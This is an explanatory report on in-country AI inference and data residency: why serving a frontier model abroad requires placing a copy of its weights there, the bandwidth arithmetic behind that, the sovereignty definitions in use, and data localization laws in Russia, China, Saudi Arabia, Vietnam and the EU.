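# In-country AI inference and the copying of frontier model weights across borders

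## Where data are stored, who runs the system, and who controls the model

In-country AI inference means running an AI model on computers in the same country as the customer, such as a bank, hospital or ministry. Customers ask for it mostly because they or their regulators do not want sensitive data to go abroad. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, and a large model has many billions of them. Inference is running the trained model on an input to produce an output. A chip called an accelerator, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does the arithmetic. It can compute only with weights held in memory close to it, so in-country inference requires the model's weights to be in the country too.

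A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers, sell access to their frontier models' answers but keep the weights secret, because anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. A developer that agrees to run a frontier model in another country has to place a weight copy there, meaning one full set of the weights at one site.

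Customers use "residency" and "sovereignty" to mean different things. Some want their data stored in their own country, some want local people to run the system, and a few want control of the model itself.

### One question to a bank's assistant

Suppose a customer of a bank in Tokyo asks the AI assistant in the bank's app why she paid a fee in March. The bank is imaginary, but the providers' rules described below are the ones OpenAI and Anthropic publish.

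Her question begins with a stored record, the line for the fee in the bank's ledger. The ledger is on a disk that belongs to the bank or to a cloud company, and engineers call such stored data "at rest". If the disk or its backup is abroad, the record has already crossed a border before any AI is involved.

Next, the bank's software finds the relevant lines of the ledger and combines them with the customer's question and some standing instructions to form the prompt. It then sends the prompt over a network to the machines that run the model. The ledger stays in Tokyo, but the prompt contains a copy of part of it. On the way, ordinary processors check the bank's credentials, route the request and extract the text from any document the customer has attached. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* warns that these steps may take place outside the chosen region even when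 the customer has bought in-region inference, because the promise covers only the work of the GPUs. A PDF bank statement could therefore go abroad for text extraction before the model processes it in the chosen region.

The next step is inference, in which the accelerators process the prompt and compute an answer a fragment of a word at a time. If the accelerators are in Ohio, the details of the fee have crossed the Pacific even though the ledger is still stored in the same place.

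The answer returns by the same route, and the provider may store the conversation so that the customer can resume it later. If the assistant has access to outside services, data can cross borders through those as well. Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* explains that connected services such as Slack and Google Drive process data on their own infrastructure, which may be outside the United States even when the US-only inference setting is on.

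Providers also keep logs of use to detect abuse. On its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, and they may contain prompts and answers. Customers who want data residency outside the United States must first get approval for controls that keep most of this content out of the logs. With ChatGPT Business, OpenAI's subscription for smaller firms, a copy of every prompt and response also goes to the United States for a limited time, whatever storage region the customer has chosen, according to OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*. Two banks that have both bought "data residency" from OpenAI may therefore differ in whether a foreign server holds their customers' questions.

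### Storage and processing

Data residency is a commitment to keep data in a stated place, and sometimes to process them there too. Model weights need to be in that place only if the commitment covers processing. OpenAI offers storage in all ten regions it lists for its API, but inference in only three: the United States, Europe (the European Economic Area and Switzerland) and the United Arab Emirates. In the other seven (Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom), the company stores customer content locally but may process it, and hold it temporarily, elsewhere. The Tokyo bank can therefore buy Japanese data residency directly from OpenAI and still have all its prompts processed abroad.

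OpenAI offers ChatGPT customers two promises about keeping data in a region. "Data residency" covers storage at rest. "Inference residency" adds that GPU work on the customer's content will happen only in that region, and is available only where data residency is already in place.

Anthropic's *Data residency* describes two independent settings. The first determines where inference runs for each request, and can be set to the United States or to "global", the default, which allows any available geography. The second determines where data are stored, and the United States is the only option. An American bank that keeps the defaults therefore has its data stored in the United States, but its inference may run in other countries.

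Anthropic and OpenAI also separate storage from processing differently. Anthropic ties some auxiliary work, such as converting images and executing code, to the storage location, while OpenAI's regional commitment excludes much of the comparable work. A contract that refers only to "processing in the country" does not specify which of these steps it covers.

The stricter promise is more generally called jurisdiction-bounded inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) defines it as restricting inference to specified jurisdictions, regions or data centres, with documented assurances of residency, enforcement at the network edge, and audit logs that stay in the same jurisdiction. A service that runs on in-region GPUs but sends its logs abroad does not meet this definition. Ansari examined what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon sell and rated the mechanism as currently deployable, which means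 only that some commercial basis for it is in production.

Proof of location is harder to obtain. Ansari notes that providers' records identify the region that admitted and routed a request, but not the accelerator's physical location. For instance, every answer from Anthropic's API includes a field naming the geography where inference ran. This helps an honest provider keep records, but it is still the provider's own statement, so a bank that has to satisfy a sceptical regulator relies on a contract and audits.

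### Three demands that come apart

Data residency concerns place. Two further demands concern people and possession.

Operational sovereignty means that local people and local law control who runs, maintains and can enter the system. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) uses the term more practically, to mean the ability to observe the state of a system, make and validate decisions based on local conditions, and act on them within policy and physical limits. The paper contrasts this with legal sovereignty, which is useful because a country may have full legal rights over a data centre but no one who can restart it.

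Model sovereignty, in the strict sense, is the power to hold, run, change and keep a model without its developer's consent.

The Tokyo bank can have local data storage, a locally run system, or control of the model without having the other two. If it stores its data in Japan but runs inference abroad, it satisfies only a rule about where files are kept. Foreign law governs the machines that process its queries, foreign staff run them, and the model weights do not move.

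If the developer instead installs accelerators in Tokyo and has its own engineers administer them, some on site and some logging in from California, the prompts no longer leave Japan for inference. The bank then has residency for processing as well as storage, but it does not have operational sovereignty. Japan has a claim over the data centre because of its location, under what lawyers call the territorial principle. However, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, points out that the operator often has its headquarters in another country. Under the nationality principle, that country can make claims on the operator, and through the operator on the data centre. Which claim prevails depends on enforcement powers, the company's cooperation and treaties.

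The bank might therefore insist that a Japanese company run the site, with Japanese administrators and no foreign logins. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) describe partner-operated clouds like this one, as well as clouds that the American provider runs itself and disconnected sites with security-cleared local staff. But the model may still belong to a foreign developer. The local operator controls physical access to the servers, but it cannot lawfully copy the weights, retrain the model or keep using it after the licence ends. OpenAI does not offer partner countries a path to owning its models. Meinhardt and colleagues describe its product as access to AI capabilities, adapted to local languages and needs, without the means to inspect or modify the underlying system.

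The reverse is also possible. The bank could download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it on rented accelerators in Singapore. Nobody could then take the model away from the bank, but every question would send customer data out of Japan.

These arrangements have quite different effects on a frontier developer's secret:

- Local storage needs no weights in the country at all.
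- In-country inference on the developer's model needs at least one weight copy there, whoever runs the site.
- Local operation of that site does not by itself require another copy. It widens the circle of people who work near the existing one, from the developer's own staff to the operator's administrators and technicians, and it puts their employer under the orders of the local government.
- Model sovereignty asks for possession of the weights. For a frontier model that means asking the developer to hand over what it keeps secret.

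The number of weight copies also depends on how large an area the customer requires inference to stay within. One site can serve all the banks in a country, so serving more customers does not necessarily require more sites, though serving more countries may. OpenAI's European region covers 31 countries, and a hospital that accepts inference anywhere in the region can share a site with customers in all of them. If each country insisted on inference within its own borders, the same service would need at least 31 copies.

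### What authors mean by "sovereign AI"

Published definitions of sovereign AI do not separate these demands. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) finds that governments pursue data localization (legal rules that keep data in the country), sovereign clouds and multilingual models in the name of sovereignty. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) calls the concept "systematically underspecified". Some governments mean an entirely domestic supply chain, which most could not afford, and others mean some strategic leverage over the foreign parts of their supply chain. Companies that use the word often mean only that they run the software on their own premises.

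Two definitions show how much can turn on the choice. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, rest sovereignty on four pillars: data, compute, models, and norms, the last meaning the fit of a system with local languages and values. They treat it as a matter of degree and write it as an index,

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N,

in which each capital letter is a country's capacity on one pillar, between 0 and 1, and the coefficients w, which add up to 1, express how much the government cares about each. (They have nothing to do with a model's weights.) Capacity grows with spending, at a diminishing rate. The model pillar has an extra term:

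M = min{1, 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ·D·C}.

Here x is spending on models, a is how effectively the country spends it, and θ is how strongly data and compute reinforce each other. The index includes the θ term because control over models is hard to achieve where data or compute lags. But when x is zero, M equals θ·D·C (or 1, if that is smaller), which is positive for any country with some data and some chips of its own as long as θ is positive. A state that hosts a foreign developer's model in domestic data centres and has never held a set of weights would still score above zero for model autonomy. The index may be useful for planning budgets, but it cannot show who possesses a model.

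*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the other definition, from Cellucci and Singh, which also has four dimensions: training data, the model, infrastructure, and interaction. Interaction sovereignty requires that prompts, queries and outputs stay within the sovereign boundary, and infrastructure sovereignty requires that inference run under national or institutional jurisdiction. A bank that stores its data in Japan but runs inference in the United States fails the interaction requirement, whereas in Singh and Sengupta's index the same arrangement could at most lower a score. A state can meet the model requirement without holding the weights, because it can develop a model, fine-tune one (train an existing model a little further) or commission one for its own purposes, and a foreign developer can do the fine-tuning or the commissioned work without handing over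 the weights.

The terms "data sovereignty" and "compute sovereignty" do not fully specify where data are stored, who runs the system, and who controls the model. Singh and Sengupta distinguish data localization, which keeps data in the country but lets foreign companies access and manage them, from data sovereignty, which includes control of the technology that stores and processes the data. For compute, Ansari cites three levels from work by Hawkins and colleagues: the data centre's location, the provider's nationality, and the nationality of the company that supplies the accelerators. An American cloud company's data centre in Tokyo, filled with American chips, is Japanese only at the first level. None of the levels covers who owns the model that runs on the chips.

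Some definitions of sovereignty focus on a state's capacity to choose. Meinhardt and colleagues define AI sovereignty as a state's ability to act deliberately and decide independently about the AI it develops, deploys and governs, within a range of interdependent arrangements. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) similarly describes sovereignty as governing important systems in line with national law while keeping "sufficient" operational autonomy. A government could meet either standard with a good contract and a second supplier, even if no copy of the model weights were stored in the country.

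Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told governments at a summit in India in February 2026 that AI sovereignty meant having infrastructure, data, models and policies inside their borders and under their control, according to consensusdrift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. Taken literally, that includes model sovereignty. A buyer of American technology can get this with an open-weight model but not with OpenAI's offer of local access. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that policymakers have no language for "partial sovereignty", although in practice countries control some layers of their AI systems and depend on foreigners for the rest.

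## Why the weights must be readable beside the chips

A model produces its answer in fragments of text called tokens, which average roughly four characters in English. To find the next token in the Tokyo bank assistant's reply about the March fee, the accelerators multiply numbers that represent the text so far by the model's weights. They do this again from the start for the token after it.

### How a model produces one token

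The software first turns the latest token into a list of several thousand numbers, which we can call x. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 of them, each with its own weights arranged in matrices. The first part of a layer is attention, in which the accelerators multiply x by three weight matrices:

q = x·W_q, k = x·W_k, v = x·W_v.

The chips compare q, the "query", with the "keys" k of all the earlier tokens, and use the results to blend those tokens' "values" v, bringing in information from the earlier text. In the second part, the feed-forward network, they multiply the result by more matrices, which are usually larger. The new list of numbers becomes the x of the next layer. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and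 begins another pass.

The accelerators keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. The weights also stay the same from one token to the next, but the small stores inside the processor cannot hold them all, so the accelerators reload them from memory on every pass, as *BOOST* (2026) describes. A single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, requires 436 MB of weights at each step, according to *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026).

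*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026), a paper from Dell Technologies, compares how much arithmetic a chip does with how much data it has to read. A model with P weights needs about 2P operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. If each weight takes up two bytes, the chip also has to read 2P bytes, so it performs about one operation per byte. An NVIDIA H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so when it serves a single user, its arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time. This is why manufacturers put stacks of very fast memory right next to the processor, and why the distance between the weights and the chip matters.

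### Encryption at rest and in transit

A developer can encrypt the weights on their way to the accelerators. Encryption at rest scrambles the file on a disk with a secret key, so a thief who takes the disk without the key can't read the weights. Encryption in transit protects data on a network, so someone who taps a cable between California and Tokyo records only unreadable data.

With either kind of encryption, the weights must be decrypted before the chip multiplies them. Suppose a weight is 3 and the layer's input is 5, so the correct product is 15. If a cipher has turned the 3 into an 8, the chip computes 40, and decrypting 40 does not give 15. A good cipher leaves no usable relation between the original numbers and the encrypted ones, so a model running on encrypted weights would produce gibberish.

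The server has to decrypt the weights into readable form, called plaintext, before the accelerator can use them. The decryption key, or something that can use it, has to be at the site too, so sending the weights abroad encrypted only delays when they become readable there. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the machine can in principle copy the weights. Enclaves, which are hardware-isolated areas whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read, reduce the number of people who could see the plaintext. Special cryptographic schemes allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but they are much slower.

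The accelerators need both the weights and the customer's prompt in plaintext, so the two must be readable in the same place.

### A model of known size

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their frontier models, so this section uses an open-weight model, Mistral Large 4, in their place. The French developer Mistral published its weights on 29 October 2026, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral (2026) gives the model's size as 1.05 trillion parameters, treated here as weights, with 52 billion active per token. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives 49 to 52 billion active parameters for the preview version. Using the lower figure would shorten the single-token times below by about 6 per cent.

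The active number is much smaller than the total because the model is a "mixture of experts". Most of its weights belong to 128 sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses only four of these plus one shared expert. The next token may need a different four, so the site must hold all 1.05 trillion weights, although it reads only about 5 per cent of them for any one token.

At one byte each, the weights fill 1.05 TB. NVIDIA sells an eight-GPU server, the DGX B200, with 1,440 GB of GPU memory, so the whole model fits and leaves 390 GB for other uses. The eight GPUs together can read 64 TB per second from that memory. Reading the 52 GB of active weights therefore takes

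52 GB ÷ 64 TB/s ≈ 0.8 milliseconds.

The server's fastest network ports run at up to 400 gigabits per second, which is 50 GB per second. If the weights had to come through one such port for every token, the same read would take

52 GB ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 1 second.

Reading the weights for a 300-token reply would take about a quarter of a second from memory, or more than five minutes through the port. The table extends the comparison to all eight of these ports and to the newer DGX GB300, a rack of 72 GPUs. NVIDIA specifies up to 576 TB/s of memory bandwidth for the rack and 72 ports of 800 gigabits per second. The times assume that every component runs at its full rated speed.

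| Where the weights come from | Rate | Active weights for one token (52 GB) | Whole model (1.05 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the eight-GPU server | 64 TB/s | 0.8 ms | 16 ms |
| One 400 Gb/s port | 50 GB/s | 1.04 s | 21 s |
| All eight such ports | 400 GB/s | 0.13 s | 2.6 s |
| Memory of the 72-GPU rack | 576 TB/s | 0.09 ms | 1.8 ms |
| All 72 ports of the rack | 7.2 TB/s | 7 ms | 146 ms |

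Sending the whole model abroad once takes 21 seconds over a single fast port, so bandwidth is an obstacle only if the accelerators have to fetch the weights from the home country again for every token.

### What batching and caching change

Services usually group many users' requests into a batch, so each weight that the accelerators read serves every request in the batch that needs it. *Cache-Resident LLM Inference in GB-Scale Last-Level Caches* (2026) explains that this works for the weight matrices because they are the same for every query. Singh calculates that an H100 would need a batch of about 295 requests before arithmetic, rather than reading the weights, limited its speed.

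The KV cache does not benefit in this way, because each user has their own. *BOOST* gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Its weights take up 670 GB, and each user with a conversation of about 32,000 tokens adds 1 GB of cache. On the eight-GPU server above, the weights would leave room for about 770 such users, if memory were the only limit. As the batch grows, the caches eventually make up most of the data read. *HiKV* (2026) measured the cache's share of memory traffic for Llama-3-8B with long texts, and it rose from around 20 per cent with one request to over 90 per cent with 64.

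Batching would therefore help a developer who wanted to send weights from its home country, since hundreds of users could share each transfer. But it would not shorten the transfer, and with a mixture of experts it would lengthen it, because different users' tokens need different experts. If the choices are spread evenly, 64 simultaneous requests use about 87 per cent of the 128 experts in a layer (1 − (124/128)^64), so the server needs most of the 1.05 TB at every step. Over one port, each step would take around 20 seconds, and a 300-token reply would take more than an hour and a half.

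Processing the prompt is less of a problem than generating the answer, because the accelerators can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel. One pass over the weights is enough for any prompt that fits in memory. A bank that wanted only a one-word verdict on each of a thousand transactions might tolerate a 20-second transfer of the weights, but a customer waiting for a paragraph would not.

If the Tokyo server cached each weight when it first arrived, it could generate later tokens without fetching anything from California, which would remove the delay. But the server would then hold the full set of weights, which the developer was trying to avoid.

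### Streaming the weights from home

The speed objection is largely about cost. If all 72 ports of the newer rack carried weights, one user's token would take 7 milliseconds, which is fast enough for conversation, and a full pass for a large batch would take about a seventh of a second. But for a single rack, the developer would need 57.6 terabits per second of international capacity, running continuously, to replace memory the rack already contains.

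Distance also causes delay. Light travels through fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a request to a site 10,000 km away takes at least 100 milliseconds to return anything. The model selects each layer's experts only when computation reaches that layer. Fetching them on demand would therefore add at least 8 seconds per token for a model with 80 layers. To avoid this delay, the home site would have to send every expert continuously, including those the model doesn't use.

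*Who Needs DRAM?* (Atmer, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of this second kind for use inside a data centre, to avoid the waste of keeping the same weights in the memory of every server that runs a model. A central "weights server" sends the weights into a 1,000-km loop of optical fibre, where they circulate as light. Each server taps the loop and feeds the weights straight into its arithmetic units as they go past, without storing them. In the case study, which uses Llama-3-70B at one byte per weight, each eight-accelerator server receives 25.6 TB per second. One loop could supply up to 88,000 accelerators. The design has been evaluated only by calculation, but it suggests that an accelerator could run a large model without ever holding a full set of weights in its own memory.

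Streaming the weights around a loop would not keep them secret from whoever runs the server. The packets contain the raw numbers of the weight matrices, already laid out for the arithmetic units, and every chassis receives the complete stream. The stream takes 5 milliseconds to go round the loop, so anyone who could record a chassis's feed for that long would have the whole model. Encryption would protect the stream in transit, but each chassis would have to decrypt the weights before multiplying.

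Streaming the weights from California to Tokyo would have the same weakness. They would arrive in Japan in usable form thousands of times an hour instead of once, and the developer would depend on the Japanese operator not to save them. Faster networks could make streaming practical but would not remove this dependence. At most, the developer could stop sending the weights, which would immediately disable the server of an operator who had not saved them.

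### Sending the prompt instead

A prompt of 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long report, is about 40 KB of text at about four bytes per token. The active weights for a single token of Mistral Large 4 are 1.3 million times larger. The prompt would pass through the 400-gigabit port in less than a microsecond, and the round trip to a distant country would add perhaps a tenth or a fifth of a second once per exchange, not for every token.

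The accelerators turn the prompt into a much larger cache of keys and values. In Singh's calculation, Llama-3-70B's cache takes up 327,680 bytes per token, so the 40 KB prompt produces 3.3 GB. But the accelerators create the cache in their own memory and read it from there, so only the text has to be sent to them.

Sending prompts abroad uses hardware more efficiently than copying the weights into each country. A single large site can combine requests from many countries into full batches, so that each reading of the weights serves more people. A site that serves only Japan needs its own servers and its own 1.05 TB in memory, even at four in the morning when few customers are using it. The weights do cross the border only once, while prompts cross it every day, and 26 million prompts of this length would add up to more bytes than the weights. A large service might reach that number before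 long, but neither total would seriously burden a modern network.

If only engineering mattered, a provider would usually send the text to wherever it had spare accelerators. If a rule requires the text to be processed in the customer's country, the provider has to send the weights there instead.

### What counts as a copy

The definition of a weight copy counts sites because everything at one site shares the same building, staff and government.

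Replicas are extra sets of the weights at the same site. If the Tokyo data centre runs the model on 20 eight-GPU servers, it holds 20 sets in GPU memory and usually at least one more on disk for restarting the servers. Together these count as one weight copy in this sense, but a thief needs only one set. Adding servers in Tokyo does not expose the weights to another government, but it gives technicians more machines to maintain.

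If the bank wants the service to survive an earthquake, the developer may have to keep a second copy of the weights in Osaka. If that copy is encrypted and its key stays in California, nobody in Osaka can run the model yet, but anyone who later obtains the key can. The developer could also keep nothing on disk in Japan and load the weights from home whenever a server starts, which would take about 21 seconds over the port described above. Shutting down the servers would erase the copy, because GPU memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but while they were running the site would hold plaintext weights like any other site.

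A smaller version of the model can be nearly as valuable as the original. *Mistral Large 4* (Lautier) lists a version compressed to four bits per weight that takes up about 610 GB and runs on four GPUs. Outside developers have made versions as small as 233 GB, though no one has publicly measured how much quality these lose. Someone stealing weights may therefore need to move much less data than the original contains.

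The developer has to repeat the transfer for each update. Mistral (2025) released Mistral Large 3 on 2 December 2025 and scheduled it to be deprecated in favour of Large 4 on 31 October 2026, about eleven months later. Mistral's *Changelog* (2026) lists two other general-purpose models in between, Small 4 in March and Medium 3.5 in April. Large 4 appeared as a preview on 6 October, and Lautier reports three more weeks of training before the final release. A foreign site that offered both the preview and the final release would have received two full sets of weights within a month. Each set needs secure delivery, and the developer needs some assurance that the site has deleted the old one.

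### Keeping the weights at few sites

Some proposals for controlling advanced AI depend on knowing where every copy of a model is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one government could check that another was keeping to an agreement about AI. Many possible agreements would require monitoring inference, and therefore every running copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep the weights inside a data centre with strong security and monitor that data centre closely. If a copy leaks, its new holder can run the model unmonitored.

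In-country inference can be compatible with this. Inspectors can visit a data centre in Japan as well as one in Ohio, and the proposal requires only that the weights stay inside a guarded site. But the Japanese government would have to agree to the inspections, and so would the government of every other country with a copy. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. They also describe a case in which international verification might be unnecessary, because export controls on chips and very strong security around the weights let the United States control frontier development through domestic law. Copies under foreign jurisdiction would make this control harder to sustain, since the security would partly depend on other states.

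Prompts and answers are small, which helps with security at each site. Scher and Thiergart discuss limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of, for example, 128 chips, so that there is enough bandwidth for users' conversations but not for joining a large training run elsewhere. Their purpose is to detect or prevent secret training, but such a limit would also slow theft. At four bytes per token, an outgoing link of 1 MB per second could carry 250,000 tokens of answers per second, while 1.05 TB of weights would take about 12 days to copy out. Even the 610 GB version would take a week, which gives the site's guards some time to notice. The limit would not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, and Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they review still need years of research and development.

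## What data localization laws require, and what they leave unsaid about models

A data localization law requires data to stay in a country or allows it to leave only under certain conditions. The laws below, from Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and the European Union, mostly concern personal data. None sets a general rule for where companies must run AI models. The laws affect model weights only indirectly, by determining whether prompts containing personal data can be sent abroad.

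Their rules fall into three types:

- A local-copy rule requires a company to keep a copy of the data in the country but lets it process other copies elsewhere.
- A conditional-transfer rule lets data leave if the company meets certain conditions, such as signing an approved contract or passing a government review.
- An export ban keeps the data in the country altogether.

Suppose a bank wants to use a frontier model whose weights are in the United States. Under a local-copy rule, it can send prompts to the United States as long as it keeps its ledger at home. Under a conditional-transfer rule, it can send prompts once it has met the conditions. An export ban, read strictly, allows only in-country inference, because prompts may not leave the country. But the ban does not require the American developer to send its weights. The bank could run an open-weight model instead, or use no model.

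A law that lets data leave the country only under certain conditions works like an export ban for a company that can't meet them, so how officials apply the law can matter as much as its wording.

### Russia: a local copy, and perhaps more

On 21 July 2014, President Putin signed Federal Law 242-FZ, which amended Russia's main data protection statute, Federal Law 152-FZ of 2006. Richter (2014), in *Personal data to be stored in Russia only*, expected it to affect mainly foreign social networks, mail services and booking sites. The amended Article 18(5) set a local-copy rule. As Morgan Lewis' *Data Localization Laws* summarises it, companies that collected Russian citizens' personal data had to record, store and update them "initially" in Russian databases. They could then send a copy abroad under the separate rules of Article 12, which require them to notify the regulator.

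Federal Law 23-FZ of 28 February 2025 rewrote Article 18(5) with effect from 1 July 2025, according to the Russian law firm ALRUD (2025). In a side-by-side English comparison by Lidings, another law firm, the old version required an "operator", the company that decides how to use the data, to use databases in Russia for recording, systematization, accumulation, storage, updating and retrieval. The new version forbids anyone collecting personal data from using databases outside Russia for the same six operations. According to Denuo's *Tougher personal data localisation requirements from 1 July 2025* (2025), it also covers processors, the companies that handle data on an operator's instructions. An AI provider working for a Russian bank would normally be a processor. Both versions make the same exceptions for treaty and legal obligations, court proceedings, the work of public bodies, and journalism,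 science and the arts.

The reach of the new wording is unclear. EPAM's *Localisation of Personal Data and Special Categories of Data Subjects* (2025) warns that the authorities may treat it as an almost complete ban on foreign servers. Shine's *Russia to ban overseas storage of personal data starting July 1*, a press account, describes it as already requiring every stage of data handling to take place in Russia.

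The text of the Russian rule is narrower than the broad reading. It applies "when personal data is collected", and its six operations do not include "use" or "transfer", which Article 3 of the same statute lists separately in its general definition of processing. On the narrow reading, a Moscow bank that first recorded a customer's question in a Russian database could then send it abroad for inference if it followed Article 12. On the broad reading, the rule becomes an export ban, and only in-country inference is safe. On either reading, the bank would be in breach if its app sent the question straight to a foreign service that stored it.

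### China: state approval for large exports

Article 37 (in the original numbering) of China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, applies to operators of "critical information infrastructure", which includes important systems in energy, transport and finance. It requires them to store in mainland China the personal information and "important data" they collect there. If they need to send any of it abroad, they must first pass a security assessment by the state.

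The Personal Information Protection Law applies more widely. The legislature adopted it on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November, according to NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*. Article 40 extends the local storage and security assessment duties to any company that handles more personal information than a threshold set by the internet regulator, and Article 36 imposes similar duties on state bodies. Under Article 38, other companies can choose a security assessment, certification by an approved body, or a standard contract with the foreign recipient. Article 39 also requires informing the people concerned and obtaining their separate consent.

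In March 2024 the regulator set thresholds for companies that do not run critical infrastructure. Those that export the ordinary personal information of fewer than 100,000 people in a year need none of the three procedures. Companies need a security assessment if they export the ordinary information of more than one million people, or the sensitive information of at least 10,000. The regulator also exempted exports that a contract with the individual requires, such as those for cross-border payments and hotel bookings.

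A bank's AI assistant would soon reach the lower limit. Article 28 classes financial accounts as sensitive, so a Chinese bank would need the state's approval if 10,000 customers asked about their fees in one year and the inference took place abroad. The bank would have trouble arguing that explaining a domestic fee requires a foreign server. If the regulator refused, the rule would in effect ban the bank from sending this data abroad.

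The bank would still be subject to the law if it moved the inference to Singapore. Article 3 of the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (DigiChina, 2021) covers all handling of personal information within China and, in certain circumstances, information about people in China that is handled abroad.

Both Chinese laws mention AI. Article 62 of the Personal Information Protection Law instructs the regulator to develop rules for new technologies, including AI and facial recognition. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and computing power and calls for ethical rules and risk monitoring. Neither provision covers model weights or where inference takes place.

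### Saudi Arabia and Vietnam: conditions for transfer

Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law dates from 2021, and a royal decree amended it in 2023. Article 29 allows personal data to go abroad only if the receiving country or entity protects it at least as well as Saudi law does (Chambers, *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, 2025). The Saudi Data and AI Authority published the current transfer regulation on 1 September 2024, and it took effect that day (PwC, *Summary of the Data Transfer Regulations*). Companies can use safeguards such as binding common rules and standard contractual clauses, which are ready-made contract terms that bind the foreign recipient (Baker McKenzie, *Saudi Arabia updates Data Transfer Regulations*, 2024).

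A company must assess the risks before it transfers sensitive data or makes continuous transfers. The assessment covers the purpose and legal basis, the scope and geography of the processing, the safeguards, and the likelihood of harm, according to a summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' articles. A Saudi bank whose AI assistant sends prompts abroad all day would need this assessment because its transfers are continuous. The authority can revoke an exemption if the safeguards prove inadequate, and the company must then stop the transfers.

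Vietnam's Law on Data, dated 30 November 2024, came into force on 1 July 2025, according to Chambers' *New regulations on data management*. It sets separate rules for exporting data that the state classes as "important" or "core". The *Law on Personal Data Protection* (National Assembly of Vietnam, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. A company that completes a transfer assessment under the personal data law does not have to repeat it under other data laws (Article 5).

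Article 20 treats three activities as cross-border transfers: moving data stored in Vietnam to a storage system abroad, giving data to an organization or person abroad, and using a platform outside Vietnam to process personal data collected in Vietnam. Cloud inference on a foreign server falls into the last category.

The bank does not need permission in advance to send prompts to California, but it must assess the transfer's impact and submit the assessment within 60 days of the first transfer. One assessment covers the bank's whole period of operation, with updates when circumstances change. The data protection agency can carry out one routine inspection a year, and it can order a company to suspend transfers if someone is using the data for activities that may harm national defence or security. The maximum fine for an unlawful transfer is 5 per cent of the previous year's revenue.

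Some transfers need no assessment, including those by competent state agencies, employers' storage of staff data on cloud services, and people's transfers of their own data. Small companies and start-ups may postpone several other duties for five years, but not those in Article 20. The law does not cover de-identified data.

Article 30, which covers AI and related technologies, requires companies to process personal data only for the correct purpose and within the necessary scope, to classify AI processing by risk, and to control access. A company could comply with these requirements using accelerators in Hanoi or in Ohio, and the article contains nothing about model weights.

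Neither of the two laws has a general rule requiring a local copy of data. Decree 53 of 2022, issued under Vietnam's cybersecurity law, did require Vietnamese companies to keep a copy of certain user data in the country, but it did not require them to run inference there.

### The European Union: grounds for transfer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not require anyone to keep a copy of personal data in Europe. Chapter V (Articles 44 to 50) allows personal data to leave the European Economic Area if the transfer has one of several legal grounds.

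An adequacy decision under Article 45 of the GDPR is the simplest transfer mechanism for a company to use. The European Commission examines a country's laws and decides whether they protect personal data well enough. If it decides they do, companies can send personal data there without special authorisation.

Where there is no adequacy decision, Article 46 allows a company to provide its own safeguards, usually the Commission's standard contractual clauses. The sender and the recipient both sign these, and the recipient agrees to follow European data protection rules. A contract cannot bind the recipient's government, so the sender also has to check whether local law would prevent the recipient from complying. Article 49 adds exceptions for specific situations, such as when the person concerned has given explicit consent or has a contract that makes the transfer necessary. European regulators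 interpret these exceptions narrowly, and a bank could hardly base a permanent service on them.

The European Commission's July 2023 adequacy decision for the United States covers only companies participating in the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's Court of Justice had struck down two earlier arrangements, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because American surveillance practices did not meet European standards, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) recounts.

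Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision, and the court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) sets out his four grounds:

- The rules for appointing and dismissing judges of the Data Protection Review Court, the American body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance, do not make it independent enough. The General Court held that they do not undermine the safeguards EU law requires.
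- No law previously established the Data Protection Review Court as a tribunal. The General Court held that what matters is whether the text that created it guarantees independence, whatever that text's formal status.
- American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. The General Court considered judicial review afterwards sufficient.
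- The president can secretly update the list of purposes for bulk collection. The General Court did not find this contrary to European human rights case law.

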